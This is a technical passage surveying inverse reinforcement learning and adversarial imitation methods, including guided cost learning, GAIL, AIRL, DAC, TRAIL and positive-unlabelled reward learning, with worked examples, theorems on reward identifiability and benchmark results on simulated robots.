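In the maximum entropy model, a path $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ has probability $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible paths. For a robot arm, nobody can compute this sum. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from samples instead. If a sampler picks path $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$, then

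$$Z = \sum_\tau e^{R(\tau)} = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{q(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

Dividing by $q(\tau)$ corrects for the sampler picking some paths more often than others. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average for any sampler that can produce every path, but some samplers give much noisier estimates. In the taxi example, the route with the awkward turn had a reward of −1.39 and the other route had a reward of 0, so $Z = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The table shows the estimate that a single sampled route would give.

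| Sampler takes the turn | Estimate if it drew the turn | Estimate if it drew the other route |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 100 |

Each row averages to 1.25. But a sampler that takes the turn 99% of the time will take it on every route in about 60% of batches of 50, and the estimate is then 0.25. The sampler in the middle row gets the exact answer from one route because it picks each route in proportion to $e^{R}$. A learner that maximises its reward plus the entropy of its choices also ends up picking routes in this proportion. The policy that IRL has to train anyway is therefore also the best source of samples for estimating $Z$.

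In each round of guided cost learning, the current policy makes a few attempts, which are added to a pool of all earlier ones. The algorithm then changes the reward to make the demonstrations more probable, using the pool to estimate $Z$, and improves the policy slightly under the new reward. Because the pool comes from many policies, $q$ in the formula becomes the average of their probabilities. Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to the pool, because without them small batches often missed the high-reward paths and the objective grew without limit.

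In simulated tasks such as inserting a peg into a hole, they compared this with earlier methods that drew all their samples from one fixed distribution. Giving those methods more samples generally did not help. This was early evidence that samples from the current learner are more useful than a larger number of samples from another source.

Finn and colleagues then tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People moved the robot's arm through each task 25 to 30 times, and the method fitted a neural-network reward to the recordings. The robot learned to place a dish in a rack every time, whereas a hand-written cost function had produced a motion that cracked a plate. On a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the policy trained together with the reward succeeded in 84.7% of attempts, against 10% for an earlier IRL method. But new policies trained on the finished reward succeeded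 in only 34%.

They concluded that the learned rewards for complex motions explain the demonstrations only locally. They advised keeping the policy and discarding the reward, which is also what GAIL does.

### A discriminator that knows the learner's probabilities

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is mathematically a generative adversarial network with a special discriminator. An ordinary discriminator has to learn how expert and learner behaviour compare. But the learner is a program that can report the probability of its own choices, so only the expert's half of the comparison needs learning. For simplicity, let each action have one definite result. The discriminator for a whole path is then

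$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}$$

This is correct for every path when $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$ equals the expert's probability of taking that path. That solution does not depend on the learner's probability $q$, so the best $R$ stays the same as the learner changes.

The equivalence has three parts. The quantity $-\log Z$ acts as the classifier's bias, a constant added to the score of every path. Training the bias makes the average of $D$ equal one half over an equal mixture $\mu$ of expert and learner paths. Rearranging that condition gives

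$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{R(\tau)}/Z + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q(\tau)}\right]$$

which is the importance-sampling estimate with demonstrations mixed into the pool. With $Z$ at this value, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the reward parameters is the same as the gradient in guided cost learning. Finally, if the learner receives the logit of $D$ as its reward, it gets

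$$\log D(\tau) - \log(1 - D(\tau)) = R(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$$

The average of this quantity over the learner's paths is the learner's expected return plus its entropy, minus a constant. Training the classifier therefore fits the reward, and training the learner to fool it is maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), not Finn and colleagues, were the first to run this algorithm. They call it GAN-GCL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it performed badly. With 50 demonstrations on Ant, it scored 461, while the expert scored 1,538. On HalfCheetah, it scored −671, while the expert scored 1,811. A discriminator that judges whole attempts gets one label per attempt, and Fu and colleagues found that it overfits easily.

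### AIRL: one step at a time

AIRL applies the same structure to a single step:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $f$ is a learned function and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's probability of the action it took. No separate $Z$ is needed because $f$ can absorb it. The training loop is the same as GAIL's. The learner's reward is again the logit, and the denominators cancel:

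$$\log D - \log(1 - D) = \log\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi} - \log\frac{\pi}{e^{f} + \pi} = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ over the learner's own actions is its entropy, so the learner maximises the total of $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. That requires $e^{f} = \pi$, and since $\pi$ now equals the expert's policy $\pi_E$,

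$$f^*(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$$

To see why this is an advantage, recall that the expert in the maximum entropy model also maximises return plus entropy. Its best policy is

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ and $V$ count future entropy as well as future reward. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_E = Q - V$. This version of the advantage is never positive, unlike the ordinary one, which averages to zero over the policy's actions.

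The next table uses the earlier example, in which the expert goes left 90% of the time and the learner visits the state as often as the expert. It shows the learner's reward separately from the part of that reward that AIRL stores in $f$.

| Learner goes left | Learner's reward, left | Learner's reward, right | $f$ left | $f$ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
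| 99% | −0.10 | 2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Once the learner goes left 90% of the time, its reward is the same for both actions, as in GAIL, but $f$ is still higher for left. A new learner trained on $f$ with the same entropy bonus would also go left 90% of the time. In this example $f$ doesn't depend on the learner. In general, the best $f$ equals $\log \pi_E$ plus the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's in that state, so $f$ stops changing only when the learner also visits states as often as the expert does.

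An expert that never moves right would need an $f$ of minus infinity there. The expert must therefore be stochastic, according to *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the method's documentation page in the imitation software library.

### Reward shaping, and why the advantage does not transfer

The advantage is a poor reward to carry into a new environment. With $f = \log \pi_E$, the learner maximises the total of $\log \pi_E - \log \pi$ over its own actions. The expected total is at most zero, and it is zero only when the learner copies the expert's action probabilities in every state it visits. This holds wherever the actions lead, so if the goal moves from the left to the right, a learner trained on this reward will still go left.

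The cause is reward shaping. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every step's reward lowers the Q-value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that only additions of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best action when the dynamics (the rules for which state follows an action) are unknown. Demonstrations in one environment are therefore not enough to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

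Fu and colleagues give a small example of how a shaped reward goes wrong. From a start state S, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ leads to state B. From either state, the agent returns to S.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ in S | 0 | +1 |
| Action $b$ in S | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

Both rewards make $a$ the right choice. If we swap the destinations so that $a$ leads to B, the shaped reward still gives +1 for $a$, and an agent trained on it loses 1 of true reward on every round trip.

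The shaping term becomes wrong when the dynamics change because the reward ties the next state's potential to the action that used to lead there. If the reward depends on the actual next state $s'$ instead, the shaping term stays correct under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues state a theorem that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the current state, but the proof uses only the action-dependent example above, and the 1999 shaping result is a counterexample for rewards that depend on $s'$. Leaving the action out of the reward is still the simpler precaution.

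### A reward and a potential inside the discriminator

AIRL's full version splits $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward to keep, and $h$ is a potential that accounts for the shaping. If the true reward is $r(s)$ and transitions are deterministic, the expert's advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same form as $f$. Training is meant to make $g$ the true reward and $h$ the expert's value function. In process-reward terms, $g$ would then be a one-step reward, $h$ a value and $f$ an advantage, all learned from the same comparison of expert and learner behaviour.

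Fu and colleagues prove that $g(s) = r(s) + \text{const}$ and $h(s) = V(s) + \text{const}$ under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state. A robot may earn reward for being in a place or moving at a certain speed, but not pay a cost for the effort an action takes.
- The learned $g$ sees only the state too. This is a design choice rather than an assumption about the world.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
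- The dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links chain together. Every state must be linked to every other in this way.
- AIRL reaches the optimal $f$. This assumes an expert that maximises return plus entropy, enough demonstrations to determine its probabilities, networks flexible enough to represent the answer, and training that converges to it.

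The proof is short. At the optimum the two expressions for the advantage are equal, and collecting the terms by state gives

$$g(s) - h(s) - r(s) + V(s) = \gamma\,\big(V(s') - h(s')\big)$$

The left side does not involve $s'$, so $V - h$ has the same value at every state that can follow $s$. Linked states therefore have the same value of $V - h$, and if all states are linked, $V - h$ is a constant $c$. Substituting $c$ back gives $g(s) = r(s) - (1 - \gamma)c$.

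A chessboard shows what goes wrong without the links. Suppose a piece must move one square up, down, left or right on every turn, so it alternates between white and black. Each square then links only to squares of its own colour. Add 1 to the reward of every white square and subtract $1/\gamma$ from every black one. The changes cancel along any path, apart from an amount fixed by the starting square, so the best way to move stays the same and no demonstration can reveal the change. Allowing the piece to stay where it is links the two colours, because a square and its neighbours can then follow from the same state. Text that grows by one token at a time also fails the condition, because no text can lead in one step to two texts of different lengths.

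### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues began with randomly generated problems of 16 states and 4 actions, in which any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only $g$ recovered this reward. When $g$ also took the action as input, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. With a new transition matrix, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the shaped advantage was only slightly better than random.

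In two larger tests, Fu and colleagues again learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another. They liken the usual practice of evaluating an IRL method in its training environment to "testing on your training set". In the first test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go round the left side of a wall, which the researchers then moved so that the only way was round the right. In the second, an Ant learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

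| Method | Reward sees | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy reused as it is | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | – | −8.5 | 315.5 |

State-only AIRL almost matched training on the true reward in the maze. The disabled ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. It reached about 41% of the score that the true reward produced, so the reward transferred only partly. No other method moved the ant forward.

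The comparison with GAIL in the table is unfair because GAIL's policy, unlike AIRL's, was not retrained in the new environment. A better control is AIRL with a reward that depends on actions, where the agent had the same retraining but still tried to follow the old path through the wall. GAN-GCL failed with a state-only reward, which shows that this restriction isn't enough on its own, though GAN-GCL had trouble learning even the original tasks. AIRL's $g$ was also linear in these experiments, and only $h$ was a neural network. Such a simple reward has little capacity to overfit, which may have helped it transfer.

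Restricting the reward to states can lower scores when the environment stays the same. With 50 demonstrations of HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward took actions as input and 892 when it didn't, while the expert scored 1,811. The gap was smaller on Ant, at 1,239 against 1,089, and almost zero on Swimmer. GAIL scored close to unrestricted AIRL on all of these robots, so the structured discriminator lost little performance at imitation. The lower HalfCheetah score might mean that the robot's true reward depends on its actions, or only that the restricted discriminator was harder to train.

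Near the end of AIRL training, the learner's rollouts resemble the demonstrations. Training the discriminator only on these on-policy negatives is good for finding the learner's current faults, but the discriminator can "forget" the mistakes it penalised in earlier learners. This matters if the reward is saved for a new learner, which starts out making those mistakes. Fu and colleagues therefore used rollouts from the previous 20 iterations as negatives, as their appendix describes. Guided cost learning kept all its earlier samples, and Abbeel and Ng kept every earlier policy.

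Some later methods tried to relax the state-only rule. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on the action and builds the potential from empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Because empowerment has its own definition, there is less freedom to move reward between $g$ and $h$.

### When demonstrations determine a reward

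Whether AIRL's theorem was a special case or part of a general rule became clearer in 2021. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that a maximum entropy expert could have. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then the reward

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s') \mid s, a\right]$$

makes the expert's policy optimal and has $v$ as its value function, and every reward that fits the policy has this form. A problem with 16 states and 4 actions has 64 rewards to find. The policy provides three independent numbers per state, or 48 in all, which leaves 16 free.

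The left-right example has two natural readings. With $v = 0$ everywhere, the formula gives rewards of −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right, which are the values of AIRL's unrestricted $f$, and the expert likes turning left in itself. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $v$ set to 2.30 at the junction, 2.44 at the place on the left and 0 at the place on the right, both actions earn 0, and the expert prefers left because of what it expects to find there. The two readings predict the same behaviour as long as the destination stays where it is, but they can predict different behaviour if it moves.

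AIRL selects a value function by requiring the reward to be the same for all actions in a state. In the problem with 16 states and 4 actions, this gives 48 equations for the 16 unknown values, so usually only a constant remains undetermined. The same count probably explains why AIRL succeeded on Fu's random problems, even though the theorem requires deterministic transitions and theirs, being drawn at random, may not be. Cao and colleagues generalise Fu's result by giving exact conditions for identifying rewards that don't depend on the action.

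The equations help only if actions have sufficiently different consequences. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues describe an environment in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) where every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state has a reward 10 higher than all the others. Since no choice affects where the agent goes next, the best maximum entropy policy is to act at random, as it would be under a constant reward. Nobody could recover the true reward from demonstrations, even though it depends only on the state and all the states are linked.

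Kim and colleagues used this example to correct a common formula for stochastic environments, but it also contradicts a theorem by Fu and colleagues. The theorem states that *any* IRL method that finds a state-only reward in a decomposable environment has found one that works under all dynamics, and it does not require the environment to be deterministic. Its proof assumes that the potential must be equal at all possible next states, but only the *average* over next states has to be the same for every action. The example does not contradict their separate theorem about AIRL, which does require deterministic dynamics.

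Kim and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments with a fixed start, a maximum entropy expert's behaviour always determines the total reward of every path, up to a constant. Recovering the reward of each step from these totals means solving a set of linear equations, one per path, which works when the paths are varied enough. It fails again for the chessboard piece that can't stand still, since all its paths of a given length visit the same number of white squares.

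A known deadline can supply the missing information. The expert's last choice reflects only the immediate reward and any known final reward, because no steps follow it. Comparing that choice with earlier ones separates immediate reward from future reward. Cao and colleagues extend this to stochastic environments. The approach requires the reward to stay the same over time and the expert to adjust its behaviour as the deadline approaches.

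A second environment can replace the state-only assumption. If the expert keeps the same reward while the transitions or the discount factor change, Cao and colleagues show that the two policies together usually determine the reward up to a constant, even when it depends on actions. In the example, one would move the place on the left to the right and see which way the expert goes. The two environments have to differ enough, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this condition using the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

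*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) illustrates a practical version of this approach with Ants that have different pairs of disabled legs. Two Ants serve as sources, and a third, with yet another pair disabled, is the target. The legs pass through different states in each Ant, which makes a reward on the full state hard to transfer. Even a correct state-only reward is of little use in states that the discriminator has never seen. The torso moves in much the same way in all three Ants, so the method learns a reward on an abstract description that the environments share.

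The limit still applies to demonstrations from a single environment. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same partial identifiability and proves how accurately finite data can recover one chosen reward from the set of possible rewards. AIRL also chooses one reward from the set, and its choice is the true reward if the true reward does not depend on actions. A reward that penalizes effort, fuel use or the length of an answer does depend on actions, so it fails this condition.

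How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves with how much is acceptable for each task. Any reward in Cao's family, including the plain log-probability, is enough to train another maximum entropy learner in the expert's own environment. If the environment changes, rewards in the family can lead to opposite actions, as in the example with the swapped destinations.

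## 2018 to 2021: tests of the negatives, the reward formula and the discriminator's shortcuts

In GAIL and AIRL, the discriminator can train on the learner's latest rollouts or on older ones, and more than one formula can turn its output into a reward. The discriminator may also separate expert from learner by features that have nothing to do with the task. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested how much each of these matters.

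### Fresh and old negatives

On-policy negatives, which are samples of the current learner's behaviour, train the discriminator on the ways that learner differs from the expert. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the discriminator first learns to distinguish hopping from falling, and later to distinguish the expert's hop from a slower or less regular one. Each batch of negatives goes out of date as soon as further training changes the learner.

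GAIL discards each batch of rollouts after one update, which helps explain why it needed 25 million steps on several of the simulated robots. A real robot arm taking 20 actions a second would have to move nonstop for about two weeks to take that many steps.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, proposed DAC, which keeps its rollouts in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the learner on random samples from it. This requires an off-policy reinforcement-learning method, which can learn from steps an earlier policy took. Each time DAC draws a step from the buffer, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator. On average, DAC needed about a tenth as much interaction as GAIL, and within a limit of one million steps it scored higher on every task.

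However, the theory no longer quite applies, because GAIL's derivation compares the expert with the current learner, and a buffer mixes samples from all the learner's policies so far. The next table uses the earlier junction, where the expert goes left 90% of the time. The learner now does the same, and only the source of the negatives changes.

| Source of the negatives | Share going left | $D^*$ left | $D^*$ right | Logit left | Logit right |
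|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current learner | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half current learner, half an earlier one that went left 50% of the time | 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Earlier learner only | 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.59 | −1.61 |

With the mixed buffer, the reward is still higher for going left even when the learner already matches the expert, so the learner overshoots. The reward becomes flat only when the *buffer's* average reaches 90%. If a fifth of the buffer came from the earlier learner, the remaining steps would all have to go left to reach that average. The error shrinks as the old rollouts become a smaller share of the buffer. In principle, it could be removed by weighting each stored step by the ratio of its frequency under the current learner to its frequency in the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues left this weight out because it is hard to estimate and can make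 the updates very noisy, and they found that DAC worked well without it.

Old negatives can also stabilize training. In the three-lane example, if the only negatives come from the learner's latest policy, the learner alternates between the middle and right lanes forever. Once a buffer contains equal amounts of driving in both lanes, its averages match the expert's, and the reward stops pushing the learner toward either lane. But Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover DAC. They compared the expert with each earlier policy separately and returned a mixture of policies, whereas DAC averages over all the stored steps and keeps only the last policy.

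Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices, including how much old learner data to keep as negatives. The largest buffers worked best. AIRL's discriminator is an exception, because its formula contains the current learner's probability of each action, so it is correct only for negatives from the current learner. Orsini and colleagues found that this term significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with an off-policy method. Guided cost learning had avoided the mismatch by using the average probability under all the policies in its pool.

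### Four formulas for the same classifier

When the learner goes left at the junction 50% of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.643 for left and 0.167 for right. Researchers have turned these two numbers into rewards in several ways. Here $h$ is the logit.

| Reward | Used in | Left | Right | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | Some GAIL variants | −0.44 | −1.79 | Never positive |
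| $-\log(1-D)$ | GAIL | 1.03 | 0.18 | Never negative |
| $h = \log D - \log(1-D)$ | AIRL | 0.59 | −1.61 | Either |
| $-h\,e^{h}$ | FAIRL, a later variant | −1.06 | 0.32 | Either |

The first three formulas give left a higher reward than right. If the learner controlled only its direction here, all three would push it towards the expert. FAIRL's formula gives right the higher reward, although the learner already goes right five times as often as the expert. The argument for this formula, as Chirra and colleagues report it, is that it makes the learner spread out and cover the expert's behaviour from the outside in. In the two-action example, it instead pushes the learner ever further from the expert. It also did much worse than the other formulas in the first round of tests by Orsini and colleagues, who suspect that its exponential term produces extreme rewards.

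### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The sign of the reward matters when the learner can influence how long an episode lasts. Programs usually count no reward after an episode ends, which amounts to a reward of zero forever. Zero is the lowest possible reward under $-\log(1-D)$, so ending the episode is as bad as taking the step least like the expert's. With $\log D$, the reward is never above zero, and the learner gains by ending the episode as soon as it can.

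A small example, adapted from one by Kostrikov and colleagues, shows the first problem. From a start square, the expert steps to a middle square and then to the goal, where the episode ends. If the learner already does exactly this, $D$ is 0.5 for both steps, and GAIL's formula gives each a reward of 0.69. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is 1.38. Now suppose the learner steps back from the middle square to the start once before finishing. The expert never does this, so $D$ is 0 and the step back earns nothing, but the learner can then repeat the first step for another 0.69 before discounting. Its return rises to 2.05, so the formula gives a learner that already imitates the expert perfectly a reason to stop doing so.

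To test the effect of this bias alone, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator on Hopper with one that always outputs 0.5, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step. The episode ends when the robot falls, so the learner collects more reward the longer it stays up. Without any demonstrations, it reached a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and higher than behavioural cloning's.

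AIRL's logit can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps and gives most of them negative rewards, so the learner may do best by ending the episode quickly. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is probably why AIRL's formula did badly on a set of small arcade games.

The correction in DAC is to let the discriminator score the end of the episode as well. Every finished episode, from expert or learner, gets an extra *absorbing state*, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. An added input marks it, with 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others. The return from the last real step is then

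$$r(s_T, a_T) + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-T}\, r(s_{\text{abs}})$$

where $r(s_{\text{abs}})$ comes from the discriminator like any other reward. In the example, $D$ is also 0.5 in the absorbing state, so the learner that goes straight to the goal earns 0.69 at every step forever, or 69.3 in total. The learner that steps back earns nothing for that one step and ends up with 68.6. Going straight to the goal is now better, as it should be.

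Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided the demonstrations. With GAIL's formula and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while DAC soon learned to imitate the demonstrations.

The bias may also partly explain Ho and Ermon's high GAIL scores on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, because the formula rewards robots for staying upright. These four are among the half of Orsini and colleagues' ten tasks in which episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to mean better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas on these tasks, but adding one removed this advantage. The bias can't explain all of GAIL's success, because the constant discriminator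 reached only a third of the expert's score on Hopper, and GAIL also matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode.

A simpler way to remove the bias is to make every episode the same length. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026), which uses imitation to recognise an agent's goal, did this for GAIL and AIRL by continuing each episode after the agent reached its goal. But Chirra and colleagues found that fixed lengths made results significantly worse on their arcade games.

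### Blocks that give the expert away

A discriminator has to separate expert from learner even when the two behave almost alike, so it may use differences that the learner cannot change. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms. Human operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, and the discriminator received single camera images and readings from the robot's sensors.

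In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. GAIL worked reasonably well until the researchers added two blocks that had no part in the task. The discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and reached perfect accuracy. Its output then depended on whether a scene came from a demonstration, so the learner got a low reward whether or not it lifted the red block. The learner did much better when the researchers started its training episodes from the same block positions as the demonstrations, which supports this explanation.

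General limits on the discriminator, such as a smaller network, can't reliably remove the problem, because the discriminator needs the red block's position to judge the lift but must ignore the positions of the other two blocks. Someone has to specify which block's position is relevant.

TRAIL, the method that Żołna and colleagues propose, gets this information from the first ten frames of each episode. Hardly any task behaviour has happened by then, so a discriminator that can tell these frames apart must be using something irrelevant. Write $G(A,B)$ for the ordinary objective, the sum of $\log D$ over expert frames $A$ and $\log(1-D)$ over learner frames $B$. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

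$$G(A, B) - \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{accuracy on early frames} \ge \tfrac12\right] G(A_{\text{early}}, B_{\text{early}})$$

The second term penalises the discriminator for separating the early frames, and switches off when its accuracy on them falls below chance.

TRAIL also ends the learner's episodes early, restarting when the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. Otherwise, if the learner started to succeed, its successes would enter the training data as negatives, and the discriminator would have to separate them from the expert's by something other than success. The table shows approximate scores, out of 200, in the first twelve hours of training. The comparison method is GAIL with the same early stopping. *Data augmentation* means randomly changing the brightness, cropping and other details of the images that the discriminator trains on.

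| Task | Data augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift the red block | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | No | 5 | 10 |

The early-frame penalty makes little difference on the simple task. It makes a very large difference when there are extra blocks, but only when combined with data augmentation. Żołna and colleagues also recorded 25 more demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. The GAIL discriminator soon classified these as learner behaviour while scoring its training demonstrations close to 1. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets about the same.

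Early frames reveal only differences present at the start, so they won't show a human operator pausing halfway through a movement. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead uses demonstrations from several settings, which helps because a feature that marks the expert in only one setting is probably not part of the skill.

### Learner steps that are already good

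Early stopping keeps successful steps out of the negatives. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, keep those steps but treat the learner's rollouts as *unlabelled* rather than negative. They argue that a discriminator should separate success from failure. Expert demonstrations are examples of success, but the rollouts contain both, with more successes as the learner improves.

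Let $\eta$ be the share of successes among the learner's steps. The loss for failures is $-\log(1-D)$ averaged over failures, which nobody has identified. But the same average over all the learner's steps is $\eta$ times the average over successes plus $1-\eta$ times the average over failures. If the expert's steps are typical successes, subtracting their part leaves the part for failures:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log D] + \max\Big(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log(1-D)]\Big)$$

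$\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over expert steps and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ over the learner's. The true loss on failures can't be negative, but an overfitted neural network can push the estimate far below zero. The maximum stops the estimate from going below $-\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small tolerance.

Suppose half of the learner's attempts succeed, and the steps in them look exactly like the expert's. The best ordinary discriminator gives these steps 2/3, and the new loss with $\eta = 0.5$ gives them 1. If every attempt succeeds, the ordinary discriminator gives them 0.5. The new loss also gives them 0.5 if $\eta$ is still 0.5, because that setting treats half of the learner's steps as failures. For $D$ to stay at 1, $\eta$ would have to rise with the learner's success rate. Xu and Denil acknowledge that it should, but they kept it fixed and chose its value by testing. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations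 and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also used a fixed value of 0.5.

With the fixed value, the learner came close to the expert in simulated block-lifting judged from images, while GAIL with the same heavy data augmentation learned more slowly and ended lower. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as expert. The discriminator trained with the new loss kept classifying all of them as successes and rejected held-out failures. On a harder stacking task, the new loss beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the expert's level. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when $\eta$ was too low and as a success when it was too high. To notice this, a researcher would need either some labelled successes and failures or the true reward, and many applications have neither.

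### Half a million agents

Each of these studies changed a few choices and held the others fixed. Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 choices at random, including which of four reinforcement-learning algorithms to use and which of seven ways to regularise the discriminator. They used eight simulated environments, five in which a robot has to move forward and three in which a five-fingered hand handles an object. They counted demonstrations from people and from trained agents as separate tasks, which brought the total to ten. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and they kept every 20th step of each. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what one could expect from the best of 13 random settings of everything else.

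Rescaling the observations to a standard range, a choice that papers rarely discuss, had one of the largest effects. It often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the environment. Off-policy algorithms needed far less interaction with the environment than PPO, a nearly on-policy method, in line with DAC's results. Starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had suggested to save time, helped very little because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly made the cloned policy worse.

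Regularising the discriminator made little difference on the four easier robots but helped on harder tasks. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply the output can change when the input changes, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, came close. Without a regulariser inside the network, the discriminator did best with a learning rate more than a hundred times lower than the learner's, probably because a slower discriminator has less chance to overfit between the learner's updates.

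The finding with the widest consequences is that the best settings depend on whether the demonstrations come from a trained agent or from humans. Most imitation papers use agent demonstrations because they are easy to produce. AIRL's logit was the best reward for these when there was an absorbing state, but $-\log(1-D)$ was better for human demonstrations. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators, more regularisation and no actions in the discriminator's input.

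Orsini and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People pause to think, and the demonstrators stopped recording when they considered the task finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner could never match the demonstrations exactly. As $D$ falls towards 0, the logit reward falls without limit, but the $-\log(1-D)$ reward falls only to 0, which limits the penalty for a mismatch that the learner cannot avoid.

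The researchers had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and they say this is too little for general conclusions. They also ranked all the options by the true reward. Someone who uses imitation because there is no reward can't choose settings this way, and may do considerably worse than the study's best results.

### A searched-for formula and a discriminator near chance

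All the formulas above came from people, and most from a divergence between occupancy measures. Chirra and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write new ones by combining earlier candidates. They trained a learner with each candidate on a small version of the game Space Invaders and measured the distance between its rollouts and the demonstrations. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best was

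$$r = \tfrac12\,\text{sigmoid}(h)\,\big(\tanh(h) + 1\big)$$

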